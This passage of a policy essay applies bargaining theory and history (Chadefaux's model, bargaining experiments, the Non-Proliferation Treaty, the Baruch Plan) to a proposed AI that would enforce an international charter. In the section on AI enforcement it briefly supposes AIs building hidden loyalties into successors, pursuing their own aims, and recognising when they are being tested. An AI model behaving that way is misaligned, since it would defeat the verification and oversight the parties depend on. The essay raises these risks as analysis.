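A rising state can also reassure its rival by limiting its own rise. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why states would fight over a coming shift in power if they could negotiate the shift itself. In his basic model, states bargain over the prize and over the weapons and other resources that decide who would win a war. They then never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state can give up some of those resources now, for example by scrapping warships, so its rival doesn't have to rely on a hard-to-believe promise of generosity later.

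In the two-period example, the leader can gain by slowing its project. It expects only 0.5 if the rival attacks. If it slows down enough to raise the rival's later chance of winning from 0.05 to 0.3, it can credibly offer the rival slightly more than 1.3 in total and keep almost 0.7 for itself.

Chadefaux finds many such bargains in history. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy "second to none", which alarmed Britain. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France and West Germany put coal and steel, the basic materials of war, under a common High Authority. It could fine members but not physically force them to comply. Its monitoring would still have given early warning of rearmament, and the arrangement let the German economy grow. An international body that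 tracked AI chips could work in much the same way.

Concessions that a state can quickly reverse are less useful. Chadefaux cites the example of 30 July 1914, when the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border. The army's commander later reversed the order. A pause in AI training would have the same weakness if the leading power kept its chips, staff and models ready to resume.

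Chadefaux also considers what might prevent states from bargaining over power, and several of these obstacles are worse for AI than for navies. One is that states cannot hand over experience or skill. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because skill wins wars only when combined with material resources, and a skilled state can compensate by giving up more of those. For AI, the obvious material resource is chips, but if researchers learn to train the same model with fewer chips, a limit that restrains the leader this year may not restrain it next year. A laboratory would also struggle to prove that it had deleted every copy of a model, whereas a navy can sink a battleship in front of witnesses.

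Some capabilities can't be divided into small enough steps for states to strike a precise bargain. Chadefaux gives the example of a state's first nuclear weapon. A state that gives it up may concede so much that it becomes the one in danger, but if it keeps the weapon, it may not reassure other states. The first AI able to automate AI research could pose the same dilemma.

Sources of power may also be too valuable in peacetime to give up. Chadefaux notes that China might refuse to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours. The chips that could help a country dominate others would also run its hospitals and laboratories, so both Washington and Beijing would lose a lot by limiting them.

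Fearon's peaceful result also assumes that both states care equally about the future, and Chadefaux shows that war can return if they do not. A declining state that thinks far ahead wants large concessions now, and a rising state that cares mostly about the present will refuse them. Chadefaux suggests that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. China and the United States would roughly fit this description if America's lead in AI were growing. But he warns that nobody can directly observe how patient a government is, so the comparison is speculative.

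### Commitment problems in the laboratory

It is hard to judge from history how often commitment problems cause wars. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) cites Graham Allison's count that 12 of 16 confrontations between a rising and a ruling power ended in war. But Chadefaux points out that states often restrain themselves before a dangerous confrontation develops, and historians are less likely to notice those cases.

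Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to bargain under different rules. Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) found that a commitment problem sharply increased the frequency of conflict. When power was shifting, private information did not significantly change how often players fought. Quek also examined whether the same reasoning appeared in Japan's decision-making on the eve of the Pacific War.

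Abbink and colleagues recruited 230 students at Nanjing Audit University for the three main versions of their game. Each pair had ten tokens to divide in each of two stages. A rising player made the offers, and a declining player could accept or fight. The winner of a fight took all 20 tokens, and fighting cost each player five. In the basic version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player, one more than the rising player could offer in that stage.

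The researchers then changed one rule at a time. In one version, the declining player began with a 70% chance of winning, so an offer of nine tokens should have been enough. In another, they kept the original odds but had the computer enforce the rising player's promise about the second stage.

| Version | What theory predicts | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Large shift, no binding promise | War | 56.6% |
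| Smaller shift, no binding promise | Peace | 41.0% |
| Large shift, binding promise | Peace | 44.3% |

Both changes reduced fighting, but by much less than theory predicts. In the version without a binding promise, more than four in ten declining players still kept the peace in the first stage. They may have disliked risk or thought a full ten tokens a fair offer. Their trust was usually misplaced, since rising players who reached the second stage offered less than half a token on average. Promises that the computer did not enforce had no detectable effect on whether the other player fought.

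Enforcement prevented fighting more often when the terms were good. When a binding offer came to at least 11 tokens, in theory enough to avoid a fight, 31.8% of declining players fought, compared with 59.8% when it came to less. Rising players made inadequate offers 42.2% of the time, although they could have guaranteed better ones. A perfectly enforceable charter might also fail because the stronger side offered too little.

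Other versions of the game give some reason for optimism. Players fought less when they could exchange messages beforehand or met the same partner repeatedly. When fighting cost nine tokens instead of five, wars almost disappeared if the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage. This agrees with Powell's formula, in which a more destructive conflict allows a larger shift in power without war. Students playing for about $10 are a weak guide to how governments would act when their survival is at stake, but the experiments suggest that people recognise a commitment problem and act on it.

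### Why a permanent charter is harder to negotiate

A long-lasting agreement is usually easier to enforce. If two states expect to deal with each other for decades, each can threaten to answer cheating with cheating, and the loss of future cooperation outweighs a quick gain. Political scientists call this the *shadow of the future*. For example, two countries might leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows the other could retaliate.

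*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) points out that states must first decide which of many workable agreements to adopt. The longer the agreement will last, the more its exact terms matter, and the longer each state will hold out for better ones. Expecting a long future therefore makes cheating less attractive but can delay agreement.

Suppose an agreement is worth one unit a year and each state expects about half of it. Each state then loses about 0.5 for every year of delay. If the agreement lasts two years, raising a state's share by ten percentage points is worth 0.2 in total, so the state should not hold out for them for more than about five months. If it lasts 50 years, the same ten points are worth 5, and a delay of up to ten years could be worthwhile. Every clause would matter even more in a charter meant to last forever.

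An AI race might limit such delays, because another state could win while one holds out for years. But this pressure is weaker on a government that expects its lead to grow. It may hope for better terms next year, while its rival becomes more anxious and may consider an attack. Abbink and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which players fought more preventive wars when later rounds counted for more.

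The interim agreement that MacAskill and Hadshar recommend would be easier to sign, since a poor bargain that ends in five years does less harm than a permanent one. But it would give weaker protection to a leading power that hands over its most capable systems, because that power might have to renegotiate from a weaker position when the agreement ends.

Members that depend on a single AI may be unable to retaliate, so something else must enforce a permanent charter, most obviously the AI itself.

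### Could the AI enforce its own charter?

A negotiator can gain from losing the freedom to change their mind. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. The bet makes $16,000 the buyer's actual limit, and a seller who can see that the bet is real must accept that price or lose the sale.

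Schelling also discusses agents whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, such as a messenger who cannot be reached until the time for negotiation has run out. The other side must be able to see that the instructions are fixed. A chartered AI could be such an agent. Schelling's negotiators mostly bind themselves to get better terms, while a leading power would do so to make its promises believable. Both strategies depend on visibly giving up the ability to choose differently later.

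In the two-period example, the deal failed because the rival could not trust the leader's promise to give it 0.4 of the second unit. If an AI could enforce that promise, both would accept the deal, because the rival would expect 1.4 from peace instead of 1.3 from conflict, and the leader would expect 0.6 instead of 0.5.

Such an AI would also make the last step of a staged handover less frightening. In Fearon's territorial model, whatever power one state loses goes to the other, which then uses it to demand more. A leader that handed control to a chartered AI would give up the ability to dominate its rival without passing that ability to the rival. As long as the AI followed the charter, neither state could use force to change the terms.

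Schelling's example of the bet reveals a weakness in this plan. The seller could pay the third party to release the buyer, who could then offer more. An AI's commitment is likewise only as firm as the arrangements for changing its instructions. A change that requires every member's consent is an amendment, but if engineers from one country can secretly retrain the system, the other members are still relying on that country's word.

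Two states might try to make their promises believable by keeping separate AIs and training each one to refuse orders that would break the treaty. Neither state would have to give its most capable system to a foreign institution. But either government could train another model without the restriction, so inspectors would have to find every system powerful enough to threaten the treaty. A single, jointly designed AI would be easier to monitor. But if existing national AIs did much of the design work, each government would have to worry that the other's AI had built a hidden loyalty into the new one, or that both AIs were pursuing aims of their own.

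Enforcement by AI therefore depends on alignment that each side can verify for itself. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the other's assurance that the system follows the charter. The evidence would have to show how the AI will behave after it has become too powerful to correct, which is much harder than showing that it passes tests today. It is harder still if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

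The example shows roughly how much doubt the parties could tolerate. Suppose the rival receives the whole first unit, and the charter gives 0.4 of the second to the rival and 0.6 to the leader. If the AI fails, both get nothing in the second period. The rival would prefer this deal to an immediate attack as long as it put the chance of failure below 25%. The leader could accept a chance of only about 17%, because all its gains come in the second period.

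The members must also trust one another before the AI can enforce anything. During the handover, they will have pooled chips, secrets and staff, and the country that hosts the data centres may be able to seize them. It has the strongest reason to do so just before the AI is switched on, when the system is nearly complete but cannot yet enforce the charter. The members would therefore need physical safeguards in place before switching it on.

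Binding commitments could also make negotiations harder. Schelling describes two parties who bargain by letter and each sign an irrevocable offer before the other's arrives. If the offers are incompatible, neither can back down to reach a deal. Governments could make the same mistake by instructing their AIs never to accept less than a certain share of control. Being able to make unbreakable promises would help them only after they had agreed on which promises to make.

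## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty traded

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a nearly worldwide agreement about who may hold a technology that could decide a war. Most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five states that already had them offered peaceful nuclear technology and promised to negotiate about disarmament. The weaker states had to meet their obligations almost at once, while the nuclear powers could fulfill theirs later, so the treaty's record shows how well strong states keep promises about their future power.

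### The exchange, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear state.

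| Article | Who gives | What they give | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear powers | They will not hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help non-nuclear states to get them | One another, and states that fear a nuclear-armed neighbour |
| II | Non-nuclear states | They will not build or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in building them | The five, and one another |
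| III | Non-nuclear states | They let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material | All other members |
| IV | All members, in practice those with advanced nuclear industries | The "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology | Members that want nuclear energy |
| VI | All members, in practice mainly the five | Negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Mainly the non-nuclear states |
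| X | All members | Acceptance that any member may leave on three months' notice | A member that decides its supreme interests are at risk |

Article I bars the nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons even to their allies. In the mid-1960s the United States wanted to keep the option of sharing nuclear weapons within NATO. The Soviet Union refused to agree to a treaty that allowed this, because it thought sharing would give West Germany access to the bomb. By the end of 1966 the two superpowers had agreed to ban transfers to any state without nuclear weapons, as Stafford and Trager recount in *The IAEA Solution* (2022).

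The ban on transferring nuclear weapons was probably a small sacrifice for the leading powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Matthew Kroenig's finding that great powers tend to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons even among their allies. But it is the only clause in which the leading powers gave up a specific freedom as soon as the treaty took effect. An AI treaty could include a similar ban on releasing frontier model weights, which would require Chinese firms such as Moonshot to stop publishing theirs.

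Only the non-nuclear states' obligations had deadlines. The original non-nuclear members had to start negotiating inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring them into effect within 18 months of starting talks. The inspections cover all peaceful nuclear activities under a state's control. Article III does not require the five nuclear states to admit inspectors, and Articles IV and VI set no dates or quantities.

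Under Article V, non-nuclear states were to pay as little as possible for nuclear explosives used for civil purposes such as excavation, and nothing for their research and development. Governments later abandoned the idea of peaceful explosions, but a leading AI power could offer access to its models on similar terms, charging for computing time but not for training.

The right to leave made the treaty safer to sign. A departing state must explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, but nobody can veto its decision, and it keeps its engineers and their knowledge. North Korea, the only member to have announced its withdrawal, did so in 2003 and tested its first bomb three years later. A leading power that had closed its AI laboratories would find it much harder to resume where it left off.

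Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can also block an amendment to the treaty, which needs the votes of a majority of members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member on the IAEA's board. The non-nuclear states once had some leverage because the treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which a majority could have renewed it for only a limited period. But on 11 May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. The interim AI agreement that MacAskill and Hadshar recommend would also give weaker members a chance to demand better terms at renewal, but they might give up that chance, as the non-nuclear states did.

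### Did peaceful technology buy consent?

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow greatly within a decade. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager attribute part of this restraint to a trade in which states get peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building weapons, and they use the NPT to illustrate a formal model of such trades.

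Their evidence is mainly the order of events. At first, the superpowers negotiated only about stopping the spread of weapons. Non-nuclear states, including the superpowers' own allies, objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Some had considerable bargaining power because a 1958 US intelligence estimate had judged them capable of developing nuclear weapons within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the negotiators added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. The promise of disarmament talks also came from the wider negotiations.

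Swango (2014), whose objections Stafford and Trager discuss, doubts that this was a trade. The United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and it was willing to share nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. If a state could get reactors without signing, it is unlikely to have signed in order to get them.

In reply, Stafford and Trager cite Gibbons (2020) on what happened later. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most major suppliers then required states to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving nuclear help, and the prospect of that help persuaded some states to join the NPT. The two accounts are compatible. Article IV may have made the treaty acceptable to its critics in 1968, while the suppliers turned it into a real exchange of help for membership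 only after 1974.

Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped to persuade Egypt, among other countries, to join the treaty. Egypt signed in 1968 but ratified only in 1981, when suppliers had begun to insist on membership. This timing fits Gibbons's account, but Egypt had also made peace with Israel two years earlier. It had previously sought a military nuclear capability, and internal and external pressures together ended that programme. Technology was therefore at most one of several reasons Egypt joined.

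A supplier also loses influence when a competitor offers similar goods with fewer conditions. Egypt has since turned to Russia and China for nuclear technology and has not accepted the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's strictest inspection agreement. In AI, a state that Washington tried to reward with access to American models could use Chinese ones instead.

States may also have given up the bomb because of protection and pressure from the major powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the NPT worked because these powers made it central to their foreign policy, guaranteeing the security of states that complied and threatening those that did not. They cite Gavin (2015) for the view that the United States gave non-proliferation the same priority as rebuilding Europe and maintaining the Cold War balance of power, and Coe and Vaynman (2015) on how the two superpowers colluded to uphold the treaty.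 Collusion would have made it harder for a state that wanted the bomb to play one superpower off against the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that collusion would work as well with more than two great powers.

A state's signature doesn't show whether it gave up the bomb in exchange for reactor technology or would have abstained anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bomb is worth 30 to a medium-sized state and costs 15 to build, and that a neighbour would respond by building its own, leaving the first state worse off by another 10. The state would gain 5 from building the bomb, so reactor technology worth 6 would persuade it to abstain. Now suppose an ally promises to defend the state, which lowers the bomb's value to 20. The state would now lose 5 by building one, so it would abstain even without the technology. In both cases it signs the treaty and accepts the technology.

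Access to peaceful nuclear technology probably mattered most to states that were close to indifferent about joining the treaty. For a state under serious threat, reactors would have been a poor substitute for a bomb or an ally.

Civilian assistance may also have helped some recipients build weapons, since much of the knowledge needed for nuclear energy is also useful for weapons. Stafford and Trager cite Fuhrmann's 2012 book, among other works, for this concern. They also acknowledge some evidence from Kroenig (2009), Fuhrmann (2009) and Brown and Kaplow (2014) that states receiving technical help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. The causation could partly run the other way, because a government that wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors.

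Fuhrmann's 2009 study also found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. This result has a similar weakness, because states with no interest in the bomb have less to lose by signing. Both findings could still be right if the treaty reduced the desire for weapons while the assistance made them easier to build. A 2004 UN report estimated that at least 40 states had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice if the treaty's constraints disappeared.

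### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an AI version of the treaty, NPT+, in which a small club of states would keep the technology, follow agreed norms and compensate other states. The compensation could include access to powerful models over the internet, without possession of their weights.

Leading powers would keep their advantage and face little inspection of their own laboratories. They could track chips crossing borders and disclose their military doctrines to one another while keeping their capabilities secret. They would not need everyone's consent to begin, as the United States showed when it imposed export controls on chip technology by itself.

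Cheating also matters less under the Non-Proliferation Treaty than under a treaty that limits the leading powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a tenth nuclear-armed state would shift the balance of power much less than the first did. This might not hold for AI if a late entrant could overtake the leaders during an intelligence explosion.

Commercial pressure can weaken a regime that restricts access to a technology, since excluded states want the technology and firms in member states want to sell it. The pressure grows when the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a strict Western system of export controls. Under Wassenaar, 42 states exchange information and police transfers of weapons and related technology. A regime that prevents disasters may therefore lose support because its success makes it seem less necessary.

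Members of the club may also stop enforcing the rules. Each is tempted to help friendly states and overlook their violations, and to save money on the guarantees and threats that make other states comply. Violations can also be hard to detect. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret, and the spread of AI is probably harder to monitor than the spread of nuclear technology, with the possible exception of chips.

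Finally, compensation depends on whether states can enjoy the benefits without receiving the dangerous technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a regime restricting chips would be difficult or impossible to build if the chips a modern economy needs are also sufficient for training advanced AI. Remote access would avoid this problem, but only for states willing to depend on a service the club could switch off.

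### Why the bargain does not extend to the leaders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered weaker states benefits for not acquiring nuclear weapons and let the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. A chartered AI would require the leading powers themselves to give up control. A non-nuclear state gave up an option it might never have used, so modest benefits could change its decision. The United States would give up a lead it already has, and China would give up its chance to take that lead.

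A leading power also has nobody stronger to protect it. Small states can do without certain weapons because larger ones defend them, but major powers have been unwilling to rely on uncertain coalitions of weaker states instead of developing their own technology, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. No ally could offer the United States a security guarantee that would replace its own AI.

Major powers have signed treaties limiting their own weapons, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these treaties mostly covered weapons the signatories could do without. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, banned weapons that could harm the side that used them, and British analysts thought they would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union violated the convention anyway. The United States also accepted limits on missile defences while they seemed unlikely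 to work, and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once they began to look viable.

The Washington Naval Treaty, which Chadefaux uses as an example of bargaining over power, is a stronger precedent because its members destroyed battleships, which were central to naval strength in 1922. But each member kept a navy under its own command, whereas with a chartered AI, no member would have sole command of the most capable system.

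Stafford and Trager note that the NPT requires the nuclear powers to disarm eventually, but they treat limits on the leader's own use of advanced technology as beyond the scope of their model. Their case study therefore helps explain how a leader might persuade others not to race, but it does not explain how others might persuade the leader to give up control.

### The record of Article VI

The closest parallel to a leading power ceding control is Article VI, which requires the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament but not to reach an agreement. A 1968 United Nations draft resolution commending the treaty included a request that they pursue these negotiations "urgently".

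The American and Soviet arsenals grew for most of the Cold War and began to shrink in the late 1980s. The START I treaty of 1991, which was separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, limited each side to about 6,000 deployed warheads. Each superpower made cuts in return for cuts by the other. By then, additional warheads had little military value because each side could already survive a first strike and retaliate. An AI race might never reach a similar point where further progress stops being useful.

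New START, a later treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, L'Orient Today reported. That spring, Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider a Russian proposal to observe the treaty's limits for another year.

The NPT's members normally meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks of talks, without an agreed document. It was the third conference in a row to end that way, and members last agreed on a document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

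The immediate obstacle to agreement was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text. Iran rejected the criticism and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the document forward.

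Observers disagree about how far the dispute over Iran explains the conference's failure to produce a document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. The successive drafts support both views. Iran was the main reason for the failure, but even an agreed document would have required little of the five.

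The text shrank from 13 pages to eight, and the section on disarmament changed most. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened:

- references to the urgency of disarmament
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely
- criticism of states that modernise or expand their arsenals
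- language on a successor to New START and on no first use of nuclear weapons
- stronger wording on legally binding promises not to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons

The final draft also left out a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments, despite disagreeing about disarmament. In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, Kimball accuses them of intimidating non-nuclear states. The association campaigns for arms control, so its account of motives and tactics should be read with some caution, but the UN's comparison of the drafts confirms that the commitments disappeared. The non-nuclear majority did stop the United States from deleting support for the nuclear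 test ban treaty.

The nuclear powers also disagree about who should make concessions first. The United States wants talks that include China, whose arsenal is growing. China's representative replied that China had no interest in such talks and that the United States was trying to shift its responsibility as the country with the largest arsenal onto others. A similar dispute is likely in AI, because equal limits may preserve the leader's advantage, while limiting the leader first may let its rival catch up.

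Diplomacy later in 2026 did little to revive Article VI. After the Russian, Chinese and American leaders met, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said on 20 November that there were no grounds to speak of renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control (Lenta.ru, *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению*, 2026). The three countries do plan to discuss reducing nuclear risks (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Such talks could make an accidental war less likely without requiring anyone to give up a warhead. Six months after the conference, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

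The non-nuclear states have few ways to enforce Article VI. They have already accepted inspections, and in 1995 they gave up the chance to make the treaty's renewal conditional on disarmament. Any state that built a bomb in protest might provoke its neighbours to build their own.

Yet the treaty still has 191 parties. The only states outside it are India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. If most members had considered disarmament an essential condition of membership, more would probably have left by now. They may stay mainly because the treaty restrains their neighbours and gives them access to nuclear technology. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned after the conference that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume others would keep their obligations regardless.

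A leading AI power could sign a clause like Article VI without giving up much, promising to negotiate a transfer of control once AI was safe or its rivals had agreed to similar limits. Other states would have little reason to rely on that promise unless it included a date, a measurable first step and inspections. They would also need to withhold something the leader wanted, such as equipment for making chips, until the leader had taken that step.

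## When a leader offered to give up a monopoly

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy, and offered to give up its weapons once controls were working. This is the closest precedent for a leading power ceding control of a decisive technology. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and both countries continued their atomic programmes during the talks.

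### Two American plans

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls on atomic energy. The US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official in the department, to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led its board of consultants. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, did much of the drafting. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report the most detailed American proposal of the period.

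The report rejected any system that relied on inspection alone. Most stages in producing nuclear fuel are the same for electricity and for bombs, so inspectors would have had to argue with governments about the purpose of plants those governments were entitled to run. The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. It would also do research on weapons, because an agency that fell behind might not recognise a new threat.

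Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would have made useless for bombs by adding another isotope. The report said a skilled country could reverse the process, other scientists soon criticised the idea, and denaturing never worked. A charter that let countries keep weaker AI models would depend on a similar line between safe and dangerous technology, and would fail if countries could easily make the permitted models dangerous.

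President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American case. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it substantially. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with his own proposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
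|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities | The international authority, including all mining | The international authority, but private firms keep mining and refining | National governments, which promise not to make weapons |
| When the American bombs go | At the end of a series of stages, with no dates | After the authority is in place | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
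| What happens to a cheat | Other states get a warning and decide how to respond | Swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, which no state can veto | Each country punishes violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto stays |

### How the talks ended

Gromyko told the commission in July that his government could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part. In the autumn, a committee of scientists found no technical reason why control would be impossible, but it had deliberately left politics aside. On 31 December the commission sent the Security Council a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members had voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. Baruch then resigned.

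*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, follows the talks through nearly three more years. The Soviet Union proposed 12 amendments in 1947, and the commission rejected them. Soviet negotiators would accept periodic visits to declared facilities but no permanently stationed inspectors, and they proposed almost nothing for finding secret plants. The majority wanted inspectors to have free access to every member's territory. In May 1948 the commission reported an impasse. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in a nonbinding vote of 40 to 6, then suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

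### Who would carry the risk in between

The American and Soviet governments both proposed a world without national atomic weapons, but each wanted the other to take the first dangerous step. The American plan began with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that Washington was asking the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages before the United States decided whether to proceed. Those advantages were American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium and thorium resources.

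The United States would have given up little in the early stages, so it could have stopped partway with its bombs intact and much better intelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. The intelligence would have had military value because American planners struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials had reason to fear that a survey would prepare the way for an attack.

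The American case for going slowly was also reasonable. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people, while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser on Acheson's committee, argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed its weapons before anyone had built a system to detect a secret Soviet project. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb programme, wanted the stages to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Lilienthal's consultants thought such a schedule would signal distrust. When Acheson's committee insisted, they added only a general discussion of stages.

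Moving in smaller steps would have helped less than one might expect. In Fearon's model of gradual concessions, peace depends on each concession shifting power only slightly. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, so handing over even one would have been a large concession, and hiding one would have been a serious breach. The Soviet government could not have taken back the locations of its mines and laboratories once it had revealed them.

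The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that the authority spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement broke down, each side could seize the plants on its own territory and neither would start far ahead. This favoured the Soviet Union, because the United States would lose its lead even if the agreement failed. The members of a chartered AI could spread their data centres in the same way, but a country that obtained the trained model might gain more than one that seized a data centre.

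### How long the monopoly would last

How much Washington was offering to give up depended on how long it could otherwise keep the bomb to itself. From November 1945, Groves usually estimated twenty years. Bush and James Conant, another scientific adviser, had warned the secretary of war in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build a bomb, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The monopoly ended four years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

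An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the estimate of the monopoly's length mattered. Suppose each year of monopoly is worth 10 to the United States, each year of international control 6, and each year of an arms race 4. Over twenty years, international control is worth 120. A monopoly lasting the whole period is worth 200, so a government that believes Groves's estimate should refuse international control. If the government instead believes Bush and Conant, it should accept, because four years of monopoly followed by sixteen years of arms race are worth only 104. The two choices are worth the same if the monopoly lasts about six years and eight months.

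A leader with a short time horizon may reject the deal even if the forecast is right. Over ten years, international control is worth 60, while a four-year monopoly followed by six years of arms race is worth 64. Zaidi and Dafoe find that most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead.

Groves's mistaken forecast rested partly on his effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed to control 97% of world output. He did not share this part of his reasoning because the effort was a state secret, and his security rules kept better-informed scientists from challenging him. Officials who estimate a country's lead in AI from classified evidence could make a similar mistake.

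Powell's theory suggests that a country about to lose such an advantage might attack while it still can. Some Americans wanted to do so. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening the Soviet Union with atomic strikes on its nuclear facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. But the public was tired of war, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Europe in response. Mistaken confidence in a long monopoly also made an attack seem less urgent, just as it had weakened the case for a deal.

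### Rival explanations of the failure

One explanation is that Washington never made a serious offer. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that Oppenheimer thought the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Baruch's team believed that the plan was the most the United States could safely concede, and preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected decades of dominance. The historian Shane Maddock treats the plan as deliberate propaganda. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of a deal and was negotiating mainly so that the public would blame the Soviet Union for the failure.

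The Acheson-Lilienthal report, however, seems to have been a sincere proposal. Other officials supported international control because it was popular, or because it kept atomic policy inside the State Department. The sincerity of the offer therefore changed as it passed from one group to another. Any state assessing an American or Chinese proposal on AI would face the same difficulty, since the officials who draft an offer may not be the ones who later have to honour it.

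A second view is that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle. After August 1945, Stalin committed fully to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the project. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so Stalin may have refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep theirs. There is less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American policy, and Gromyko was recalling events in which he had played a leading part.

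Others blame the conduct of the negotiations. Wu criticises American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Baruch also spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto over punishments. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a major power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Soviet officials had a reason to care about the veto, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN, and a body that could punish without a veto might have given the United States a legal justification for using force.

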